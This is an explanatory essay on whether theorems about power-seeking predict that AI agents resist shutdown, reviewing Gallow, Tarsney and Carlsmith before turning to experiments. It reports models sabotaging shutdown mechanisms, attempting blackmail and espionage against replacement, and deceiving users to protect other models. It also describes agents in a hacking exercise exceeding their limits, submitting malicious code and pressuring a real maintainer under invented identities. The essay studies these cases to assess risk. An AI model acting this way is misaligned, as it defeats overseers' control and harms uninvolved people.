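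Turner and colleagues did suggest a link, conjecturing that very patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". Thorstad considers two arguments for this. The first is that keeping options open requires taking as many resources as possible and stopping people from interfering. He replies that an agent may value its options without valuing them enough to cause a catastrophe to preserve them. The second is that an agent that seeks power in the theorems' sense is already seeking the dangerous kind. But an agent that is better able to achieve its goals may be better able to help humanity or save the whales, if those are its goals.

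The swapping proof does not carry over directly to a choice between taking over and leaving people in charge. Its majority result depends on shutdown being a single state, whereas leaving people in charge is compatible with a huge number of different futures. Suppose an agent could settle in any of three equally accessible states after taking over, and in any of three others after leaving people in charge. Swapping the rewards of the two groups would turn every goal that favours takeover into one that favours leaving people in charge, so equally many goals would favour each option. To get a majority for takeover, one would have to show that it gives the agent more states to settle in.

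### Gallow's agent with random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asks what one could predict about a superintelligent agent, Sia, without knowing what she wants. He grants for the sake of argument that her desires are a random sample from all possible desires. Each way the world could turn out gets a random value, independent of the others. The values all have the same average and are as likely to be above it as below it by any given amount. Sia then chooses the option with the highest expected value.

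In a single choice between two acts, Sia is as likely to prefer the first as the second, whatever the acts are. But Gallow finds three biases when there are more than two acts or when one choice leads to another.

The first is towards acts that leave less to chance. Suppose one act has a guaranteed outcome, another leads to one of two outcomes on a coin toss, and a third leads to one of three equally likely outcomes. If the values of all six outcomes come from the same normal distribution, Sia chooses the guaranteed outcome 37.5% of the time, the coin toss 32% and the three-way lottery 30%. A lottery's value is the average of its outcomes' values, which tends to be closer to the middle than a single value, so a lottery is less likely to be the best option or the worst.

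The second bias is towards keeping her present desires. Suppose that Sia will later choose between two prizes, a and b, and can first change her desires in a way that would make her choose a. Gallow lets her care about whether she changes, so there are three possible outcomes: changing and getting a, keeping her desires and getting a, and keeping them and getting b. If the values she gives these outcomes come from the same distribution, each outcome is equally likely to be the best. Two of the three involve keeping her desires, so she keeps them two times in three. Gallow accepts that Sia may therefore be unlikely to let people shut her down in order to change what she wants. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler dispute this bias and argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

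The third tendency is towards choices that allow more choices later. Each day, Sia can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. With five prizes, the first is her favourite one time in five, so she waits on the first day four times in five. Taking a prize plays the same role as pressing the off switch, and Krakovna and Kramar's theorem also guarantees four-fifths with four recurrent states. So Gallow, although a critic of the instrumental convergence thesis, finds a tendency much like theirs.

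### Why more choices need not mean fewer people

Gallow's third bias doesn't even amount to a bias towards staying alive. He imagines that Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one in six chance of death. Each time she survives, she gets the same choice again. In a version with at most two rounds, she has three plans:

| Plan | Possible endings | Probability that Sia chooses it |
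|---|---|---|
| Take the safe option at once | Safe (certain) | 36% |
| Play once, then take the safe option | Dead in round one (1/6), safe after one round (5/6) | 33% |
| Play twice | Dead in round one (1/6), dead in round two (5/36), alive after both (25/36) | 31% |

These figures again assume that the values of the different endings all come from one normal distribution. Sia picks up the gun 64% of the time, although the safe option is the most common single plan. She often plays because playing leads to more choices if she survives, and because random desires are as likely to favour being dead as being alive. A longer game would make her even more likely to play.

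The same problem arises for the idea that Sia would remove people to protect her options. People might switch her off and end her choices, but they also give her decisions to make, because she constantly has to respond to what they do. A world without them might offer fewer choices. Her bias against chance doesn't settle the matter either. A world without people might be more predictable, but the success of an attempt to get rid of them would depend on how they fought back. The two biases can also conflict, because an act that opens up more choices may make the future less predictable. When asked about this in an online discussion of his draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow said he had no idea which bias would win in the case under discussion.

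He also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are very unlikely to pick either. Similarly, Sia might be more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening, yet still be unlikely to exterminate humanity. This is only limited reassurance, because the probability depends on how one divides up her choices, much as the shutdown theorem depends on how one divides up the states. If her only options were to exterminate humanity or not, the odds would be even by Gallow's own result, and the probability falls only as one adds other options.

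Gallow's weakest assumption is independence, which treats the values an agent assigns to different outcomes as unrelated. An agent that wants paperclips will value a world with a million of them and a world with a million and one almost equally. Steel is useful to such an agent because its goal follows a pattern, which random values lack. In their survey of arguments for catastrophic risk, *Artificial Intelligence*, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) object to both sides more generally that what matters is whether power helps with the goals future systems will actually have. Gallow's negative results therefore have the same limitation as the arguments he criticizes.

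*The Veto Variable* (2026) tries to avoid the problem by assuming nothing about how goals are distributed. It argues that people who can override an agent are a disadvantage to it, whatever its goal, but acknowledges that the size of this disadvantage is an open question. Thorstad's third claim depends on that size, since an agent might tolerate a small disadvantage indefinitely.

### Tarsney's partial defence

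Tarsney thinks there is some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals, and tries to state it more generally than the theorems do. His agent moves through a decision tree, where some branch points are choices and others are chance events, until it reaches a final outcome. It gives each outcome a utility between 0 and 1, which doesn't have to be a discounted sum of rewards, and maximizes expected utility.

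Tarsney's "random agent" has utilities drawn from any distribution that is symmetric between outcomes, rules out no range of utilities, and makes the agent certain to prefer some outcomes to others. The utilities don't have to be independent, but because the distribution is symmetric, similar outcomes are no more likely than dissimilar ones to have similar utilities.

Each position in the tree gives the agent a set of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with their probabilities. Tarsney takes power to be the range of these lotteries and compares ranges in four ways:

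| A position gives more power than another if its lotteries... | In a choice between the two, a random agent... |
|---|---|
| include all of the other's, and more | is more likely to choose it |
| go beyond the other's in every direction | is certain to choose it |
| include a relabelled copy of the other's, and more | is at least as likely to choose it |
| go beyond a relabelled copy of the other's in every direction | is more likely to choose it |

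Survival usually fits the first row. Suppose a robot can leave a wall alone, paint it or knock it down. The wall stays as it is if the robot is off, but a robot that is on can bring about any of the three outcomes, including the first by doing nothing. Ignoring ties, leaving the wall alone is its favourite outcome one time in three, and it then chooses at random between being on and off. Otherwise it has to be on to get its favourite outcome. It therefore stays on five times in six, and it never prefers to be off.

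Having more of an all-purpose resource can fit the second row. Suppose the three outcomes are equally likely, but a tool would let the robot raise the probability of any one of them to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/4 each. For a robot with utilities of 1, 1/2 and 0, the tool raises expected utility from 0.5 to 0.625, so the robot would accept a risk of up to 20% of its worst outcome to get the tool. Gallow had complained that some definitions make power trivially useful, just as free birthday candles are never a disadvantage. Tarsney grants that his first two results are elementary, but points out that they also imply a willingness to give something up or take risks for power.

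The third row shows that having more options isn't always an attraction. Button A gives the robot one lottery, and button B lets it choose between two:

| | Leave the wall alone | Paint it | Knock it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button A | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Button B, first option | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Button B, second option | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

Button B's first option is a copy of button A's lottery with two outcomes swapped, and B also offers an extra option. But the probability of knocking the wall down is the same in every option, so a robot presses A if it would rather leave the wall alone than paint it, and B if it would rather paint it. The extra option is useful only to robots that would have chosen B anyway, so the two buttons are equally likely to be chosen.

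### Positions that nobody can rank

For many pairs of positions, none of the four comparisons gives an answer. Tarsney proves that no better definition could fix this. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One position lets the agent veto one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets the agent raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each.

| Utilities of the four outcomes | Expected utility with the veto | Expected utility with the boost |
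|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| 1, 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please (top row) wants to prevent the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please (bottom row) wants to promote the one good outcome. A random agent will probably choose the veto if most agents are easy to please, and the boost if most are hard to please. Tarsney's conditions allow either population, so any ranking that covers every pair of positions must sometimes give the wrong prediction, unless we know something about the agents' goals.

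This puts avoiding shutdown and taking control from people in different categories. An agent that stays on can usually still get everything it could get by being off, so one can rank the two options without knowing its goal. Taking control from people usually involves a trade-off. An agent that fights its developers may gain computers but lose the developers' help, and whether that leaves it with more power depends on what it wants to do. Tarsney expects that real choices will rarely, if ever, fit his first two comparisons, because nearly every action closes off some option.

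### When almost everything is within reach

Absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, is an exception because no position is better. In the table of vetoes and boosts, it would be worth 1 to all three agents. Real agents will never have quite that much power, but getting close to it is worth almost as much.

How much an agent would risk for the boost still depends on its goal. Suppose the agent can either take the veto or try for the boost, and a failed attempt leads to its worst outcome. The agent in the bottom row should try if its chance of success is above 1/2, and the agent in the middle row if it is above 2/3. The agent in the top row should never try, because the veto already gives it everything it wants. If success is almost certain, only agents that would be nearly satisfied with the veto have reason not to try.

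Carlsmith reached a similar view in a 2025 essay, where he wrote that he had left instrumental convergence too vague in some of his earlier work. He argues that whether an agent with some incentive to seek power will do so also depends on how satisfied it would be without seeking power, how much it wants what the power would bring, how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get it, and how much it fears failure. He gives the example of an employee who could steal $10 million from her company. She would have an even chance of getting away with it, and would live on the run if she did. The money would be useful, but she may like her job, object to stealing or dread prison. Time matters too, because an agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task might benefit from hacking into more computers but have no time to do it.

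If an AI could take over the world very easily and in many different ways, most of these considerations would matter much less. It would have little reason to fear failure, and it could probably find a method that didn't conflict with its scruples. It would then take over if it even slightly preferred the result to its best alternative. Carlsmith finds it worryingly plausible that a superintelligent agent could be in this position, but thinks people may well be able to prevent this.

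Tarsney contrasts that situation with a world of many competing agents, like the present one, where even the most powerful individuals are far from having absolute power. Seeking power there is risky and rules out some attractive lives, such as a quiet and private one. He thinks that knowing power is generally useful might help relatively little in predicting how AI agents would behave in such a world.

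### Aversion to power, and the pizza order

Tarsney's agents care only about final outcomes, but a real agent might also dislike seeking power in itself. If that aversion could be arbitrarily strong, no amount of extra power would guarantee that the agent seeks it. Tarsney suspects that a tendency to seek power would remain, because someone who knows nothing about an agent should think it as likely to be attracted to power-seeking as averse to it. That seems right if we know nothing about the agent, but we know something about trained agents. Carlsmith notes that training will presumably select strongly against power-seeking that people can observe, and perhaps against thinking about it. He doubts we could easily rely on this, since the agent would have to understand how power could serve its objectives and yet consistently ignore it when making plans.

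Tarsney also leaves open how much more likely a random agent is to choose more power over less, which depends on the distribution of goals. He adds that for the first superintelligent agent, a 50% chance of power-seeking would be more than enough to worry about. He would most like to know how often such an agent would seek power when it would probably fail and failure would have serious consequences.

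His last open question is when gaining power means taking it from others. If friends ordering a pizza would all accept any toppings that one of them suggested, each has absolute power over the order and nobody has lost any. Power becomes a contest only when agents want different things and won't give way. A person holding an off switch can create such a contest, because the robot can be sure of staying on only if that person can't switch it off. The robot might break the switch, which would take away one person's control over one machine. Krakovna and Kramar's theorem doesn't prove that the robot would go further, because it models only the robot and its surroundings. A proof would need to include people who have their own aims and can respond to what the robot does.

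## What have tests of trained agents shown?

Krakovna and Kramar proved a theorem and tested no agents, so *The Veto Variable* is right to call their result analytic rather than experimental. Most of the well-known shutdown experiments since then have used language models, but Krakovna said in the 2023 forum discussion that she had not meant the theorem to apply to such models. The theorem assumes ordinary reinforcement learning, and she left open whether some version might hold for language models fine-tuned with rewards.

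Turner at first saw nothing in the theorem's formal assumptions that would exclude fine-tuning. After someone pointed out that fine-tuning penalizes drift from the original model, he accepted that the theorem doesn't cover it.

### What a language model brings with it

The proof assumes that a trained agent acts optimally for the training reward. With the penalty, the best policy is a compromise between earning reward and staying close to the original model. If the original model takes an action with probability p₀ and the action earns a reward of r, the ideal compromise takes it with a probability proportional to

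p₀ × e^(r/β),

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the original model accepts shutdown nine times in ten, and fine-tuning gives a reward of 1 for resisting and 0 for accepting. At β = 0.5, the fine-tuned model resists 45% of the time, and at β = 0.1 it nearly always resists. If fine-tuning rewards both actions equally, the model resists 10% of the time, exactly as before. So it keeps its old habits where the rewards don't favour either action. Krakovna and Kramar's proof has no counterpart to these old habits.

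The penalty alone isn't a reliable reason to disregard the theorem. Developers apply it only to the text they train on, so it doesn't directly control what the model does elsewhere. They can also weaken it or leave it out.

Pretraining makes a bigger difference. The theorem requires each goal to be as likely as its rearrangements, so being off and being in the kitchen have to be interchangeable until training distinguishes them. They aren't interchangeable for a language model even before it receives any rewards, because it has already learned to predict an enormous amount of human writing. That writing is full of people who fear death, fictional computers that fight their operators, and ordinary computers that people switch off every evening without incident. A model can therefore have learned a great deal about being off even if nobody has trained it on a shutdown request.

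It is hard to say whether imitation makes a language model more or less likely to resist shutdown. A model will resist if it imitates a frightened person or a rebellious machine, and comply if it imitates an obliging assistant. A model that resists may be continuing a familiar story and have no goal that staying on would help it achieve. Gunter and colleagues' stability bound for language models avoids this question because it is not defined in terms of goals, but it is too loose to predict what a real model would do.

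### Amodei's criticism

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, criticized predictions of this kind more broadly in a January 2026 essay. He wrote that pessimists mistake "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for proof. He argued that people who don't build AI systems every day badly underestimate how often clean-sounding stories about these systems are wrong, especially stories about how training generalizes across millions of environments. He singled out the hidden assumption that a model must pursue a single, coherent, narrow goal, and said Anthropic's researchers had found models to be much more psychologically complex than that.

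Krakovna and Kramar list this assumption first, but Amodei's doubt about whether it is true still applies. He also accepts a more moderate version of the worry, that training could make a model seek power in some particular way even if having goals doesn't inevitably lead to power-seeking.

One critic of the essay replied that power is in fact useful for most purposes, as markets, biology and computer security show. On this view, current models don't show the tendency strongly because they are still weak, and a system that never sought power would lose out to one that did. A defender of Amodei answered that a programming agent might understand that taking over the world would make its software more likely to get written, and still just write the software, because training shaped it to write code and not to maximize the probability that the code exists.

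Even if the critic is right about which plans work, trained agents may not adopt them. The defender's programming agent is easier to check. If training produces agents that only do their tasks, they shouldn't interfere with an off switch just because it would interrupt them.

### Small agents

For small reinforcement learning agents, *The Veto Variable* cites POWERplay, a software toolkit that measures incentives to seek power in grid worlds, including worlds with several agents. These measurements show which positions would be useful for many goals, but not which goal a particular network has learned.

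The grid-world agents in Carissa Cullen and colleagues' test of Thornley's proposal did face shutdown, but the researchers had trained them on choices about shutdown. We can therefore learn little from their behaviour about agents that encounter an off switch for the first time. The maze-solving network has a similar problem, since training had rewarded it for eating the cheese that ended its game.

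### Shutdown during a maths test

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that investigates dangerous behaviour in AI systems, published the best-known shutdown test in 2025. A language model worked through maths problems on a computer. Partway through, a message warned it that asking for the next problem would shut the computer down. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 frequently sabotaged the shutdown mechanism so that it could finish, sometimes even when its instructions had told it to allow the shutdown. Other models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, sabotaged it less often. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reported the result under the line "Increasingly smart systems really want to preserve themselves".

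Two Google DeepMind researchers, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, doubted that reading. In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, they rebuilt the test and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each of several sets of instructions:

| Instructions and timing | Runs in which the model immediately accepted shutdown |
|---|---|
| No advance warning, shutdown before the task is finished | 7% |
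| Advance warning that a shutdown message may come and the model must comply | 84% |
| Clear statement that allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same statement, and the model will be wiped and replaced by a newer one | 100% |
| No advance warning, shutdown after the task is finished | 100% |

The rate of sabotage was lower than 93%, because the test counted any action other than immediately requesting the next problem as a failure, including an attempt to hand in the answers early. When the model didn't comply, its written reasoning mentioned finishing the task or at least keeping the work it had done.

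The clearer instructions also worked on o3 and its smaller relative o4-mini, neither of which tried to avoid shutdown in 500 runs. If there are no failures in 500 runs, the true failure rate in that set-up is unlikely to be above about 0.6%. For 1,000 runs without a failure, the limit is about 0.3%. Rajamanoharan and Nanda don't claim that their wording would work everywhere.

Palisade had meanwhile tried stricter wording. One prompt ordered the model to allow shutdown even if the task was unfinished, and added that this "should take priority over literally any other instruction". Futurism's *Go Out Swinging* covered Palisade's tests of o3, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and xAI's Grok 4. It reports Palisade's finding that removing the ambiguity reduced resistance but "often does not eliminate it, even when the prompt is quite stringent". Rajamanoharan and Nanda ran Palisade's prompts in their own version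 of the test and confirmed that those prompts worked less well than the ones they had written themselves. Small differences in wording seem to matter a lot, which is a problem for anyone writing the instructions.

"Ambiguity" seems too generous a word for the second row of the table. One reader of the post observed that somebody who had agreed to hand over their pen if asked during a maths quiz would not normally hide it. The model did something comparable in up to 16% of runs. It might be better to say that the model had two instructions and sometimes prioritized the wrong one. It may also have thought the shutdown message was a puzzle. In runs with an advance warning, 89% of the failures included reasoning about whether the message was part of the real challenge, compared with 33% in runs without one.

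### Does it matter that the goal came from the prompt?

A reader who disagreed with the post argued that it overlooked the models' reasoning, which was that shutdown should be avoided because it would interfere with their task. People have long predicted that an AI would reason this way. The reader added that an explicit instruction could override the reasoning in this case, but developers can't write one for every harmful action that might help with a task.

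One of the two authors replied by distinguishing a narrow tendency toward self-preservation from a general one. An agent with the narrow tendency protects itself because shutdown would stop its current task, while an agent with the general tendency has learned in training to preserve itself whenever it can. He thought the narrow tendency and instruction-following together explained everything in the experiment, and he no longer counted the case as evidence for the general tendency. The reader saw no need for a second kind of tendency, because a model that infers that staying on helps with its current task needs only a little more reasoning to infer that staying on helps with nearly every task.

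A Palisade researcher later wrote that Palisade had never claimed to find a survival drive, and that Nanda agreed much of the behaviour came from something like a drive to complete tasks. So the two teams disagree less about the cause than the headlines suggested.

The experiment matches Krakovna and Kramar's theorem in its mechanism but not in its kind of goal. The models avoided shutdown as a means to an end, which the theorem predicts for most goals. But the user had given them the goal a few lines earlier, so training only needed to give them a habit of doing what users ask. The goal also ended with the maths test. The agent in the theorem can keep collecting reward somewhere, so it would still want to avoid shutdown after the test. All three models instead accepted shutdown in every run once the test was over, as an agent would if it only needed to keep running until its task was done.

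Training could also plausibly explain this behaviour. Developers reward reasoning models for solving problems, and a run that stops early usually gets no reward. If that taught the models to get past whatever blocks a solution, they would treat a shutdown message like any other obstacle. Training would then have reinforced the behaviour fairly directly, and the number of goals compatible with that training would be irrelevant.

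### Threats of replacement

In June 2025, Anthropic published tests in which a model had more to lose than a maths score. Its "Agentic Misalignment" study put 16 leading models from several companies into simulated situations where people planned to replace them or shut them down. Peter Salib, a legal scholar, summarized the results in a commentary for Lawfare. Essentially every model was willing to attempt blackmail, corporate espionage or even murder to avoid being replaced or shut down. (The murder consisted of letting somebody die by doing nothing.)

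These results are harder to attribute to an unfinished task, because the threat of replacement alone was sometimes enough to produce blackmail. Explicit safety warnings in the prompts didn't reliably stop the harmful behaviour, whereas Rajamanoharan and Nanda's instructions stopped all of it. But their instructions told the model how to rank its task against its shutdown, which a general warning against causing harm doesn't do.

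The models in Anthropic's scenarios acted as if shutdown were unwelcome, but it is much less clear whether they avoided it as a means to a learned goal. Anthropic designed these tests to stress the models, and the scenarios resemble many stories in the training text about an AI that learns it will be replaced and has a way to prevent it. A model that continues the story in the familiar way will resort to blackmail even if it has no lasting goal. The blackmail would still harm its target, but the theorem would not describe the process that produced it.

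A 2026 study from the University of California makes the influence of human writing look even more important. Fortune (2026) reported that language models in the study disobeyed orders and deceived users to prevent *other* models from being shut down. They did this more often when they knew that the scenario included other models. The researchers called the behaviour "peer preservation" and suggested that models may have picked up the human instinct to protect loved ones, and even strangers. Other explanations they mentioned were a general aversion to harming other agents, "or perhaps something resembling AI solidarity".

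The theorem doesn't predict that models will protect other models, because another model's survival matters to the theorem's agent only if it affects the agent's own rewards. It could affect them if, for example, the two models were working on a project together. But if models protect unfamiliar models that contribute nothing to their task, the simpler explanation is that they are imitating people. Such imitation could also explain some of the cases in which models protect themselves.

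### The July 2026 incident

All of these tests took place in invented situations. In July 2026, however, models took action against real people during testing by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization that evaluates advanced models. AISI had given seven models a hacking exercise in which they had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. It had deliberately left internet access on and disabled the developers' filters against misuse.

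UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that agents went beyond the exercise in 10 of 122 runs and took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 2. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs were affected. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

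Parts of this fit the usual descriptions of power-seeking. The model tried to gain access nobody had given it and to manipulate people who stood in the way. One agent also left public offers to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left. This conduct would count as power-seeking by Carlsmith's standard, under which hacking into extra computers for a task can qualify.

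The agent's behavior doesn't look like an attempt to gain lasting power, however. UK AISI concluded that the agent acted to complete its task. No agent tried to break out of the isolated test environment or attack AISI's systems, which an agent trying to secure its future might have done. The exercise didn't include an off switch, so it provides no direct evidence about shutdown.

AISI's mistakes made the conduct more likely. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without exceeding the intended limits. AISI also hadn't told the models to leave real people alone, because it thought that models with alignment training wouldn't need that instruction. But these mistakes can't be the whole explanation, since in some runs the agent had everything it needed to solve the challenge as intended and exceeded those limits anyway.

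### Did the model know that the target was real?

Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as part of the exercise. If it believed this, the incident shows poor judgement about what is real, and little about its aims. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a study for AISI, by replaying the incident with simulated tools. They edited the written summary of earlier work that a model relies on in a long task to include up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. Then they either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

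After about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and outside the limits of its task. But when it continued the task instead of answering a question, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 edits. When the summary also included a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Six of the seven models in this experiment, including Mythos 5, frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. A model's answers about right and wrong are therefore a poor guide to what it will do during a difficult task. This is another reason not to rely on the sensible moral answers that Thorstad got from GPT-4o.

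Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5 engaged in a form of motivated reasoning. For example, it saw that the maintainer's project contained a settings file for an AI coding assistant and inferred that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. They listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and every one they found in the models' answers supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Ordinary carelessness should have produced some mistakes in the other direction. They suspect that the bias came from training that favours completing tasks, but they had no details of the training and describe their evidence as indirect.

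### How common is it?

Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated hacking challenges and gave them to eight models to find out whether the incident was a fluke. In each challenge, the model started from a summary of failed attempts and could attack someone uninvolved in the exercise.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason in its reasoning when it held back |
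|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or not allowed |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last column qualifies the low rates. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, but mostly because it predicted that it would fail, so a more capable model with the same tendencies might well have gone further.

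The rate fell from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1, but Järviniemi and colleagues say that they can't tell how much of the improvement is real. The newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to raise the possibility that they were in an alignment test, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of its runs. If Anthropic's training did make the newer model better behaved, that would show that details of training can almost eliminate this kind of conduct, and that predictions based on what most goals have in common leave out what matters.

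GPT-6 Astra said in 89% of runs that its tools were returning fabricated results, so it may have attacked because it thought nobody could get hurt. The attacks still broke the rules of the exercise. The other models reasoned this way much less often, and most of them said more often that the online services were real than that they were simulated.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during hacking tests. The models believed they were in a simulation without internet access because their instructions said so. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. This suggests that its models rarely attack outsiders, but the search began by looking for signs of internet access, so it would have missed a model that avoided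 shutdown in a test environment without internet access.

The best explanation of the AISI incident is that the agent pursued its task too persistently. This is only partly reassuring, because an agent that deceives people to finish an exercise might also deceive them to prevent them from interrupting it, and the maths tests suggest that some models will interfere with a shutdown for very little gain. But this extrapolates from one kind of situation to another, and it depends on what training has rewarded. Krakovna and Kramar's theorem would hold even if none of these models had misbehaved.

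### Testing the theorem itself

Researchers could test the theorem, as suggested earlier, by training many networks in one building and moving them to a new one with an off switch. If the switch and three rooms are each one action away, a network that acts at random will avoid the switch three times in four. That is also the theorem's minimum, so this layout couldn't distinguish the two. Putting the rooms behind a single one-way door would be better, because the first choice would then be between the switch and the door. A network acting at random would avoid the switch only half the time, while the theorem would still guarantee a rate of at least three-quarters for any γ above 0.5. About 60 networks would usually be enough to distinguish a true rate of 60% from one of 75%. With 99 rooms behind the door, the theorem's minimum would be higher, while the rate for random behaviour would stay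 at 50%.

A network that has never encountered a switch may not have learned what it does, and might press it or pass it by arbitrarily. The researchers could avoid this problem by separating the goal from the planning. They would train each network only to predict the reward of a state from a picture of it, using states from the first building and allowing no negative predictions. An exact planning algorithm, given a full map of the new building that includes what the switch does, would then find the best policy for the predicted rewards. Each agent would therefore have a goal by construction. If the networks predict the training rewards accurately but far fewer than three-quarters of the agents avoid the switch, the assumption that training picks a compatible goal at random must be wrong. Repeating the experiment with ordinary trained networks would show how much the results change when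 the agents are not guaranteed to have goals.

Language models can't provide such a clean test, because pretraining has already taught them about being switched off. They could still help show why a model avoids shutdown. Researchers could give a model a lasting goal by fine-tuning instead of stating it in the prompt, as one reader of the DeepMind post suggested. They could then let the model come across an off switch without any instructions about it. In half of the runs, the model would learn that an identical copy will continue its work if it shuts down. A model that avoids shutdown only to achieve its goal would have no reason to resist in those runs, while one that imitates the fear of death shown by people or fictional machines would probably resist with or without the copy.
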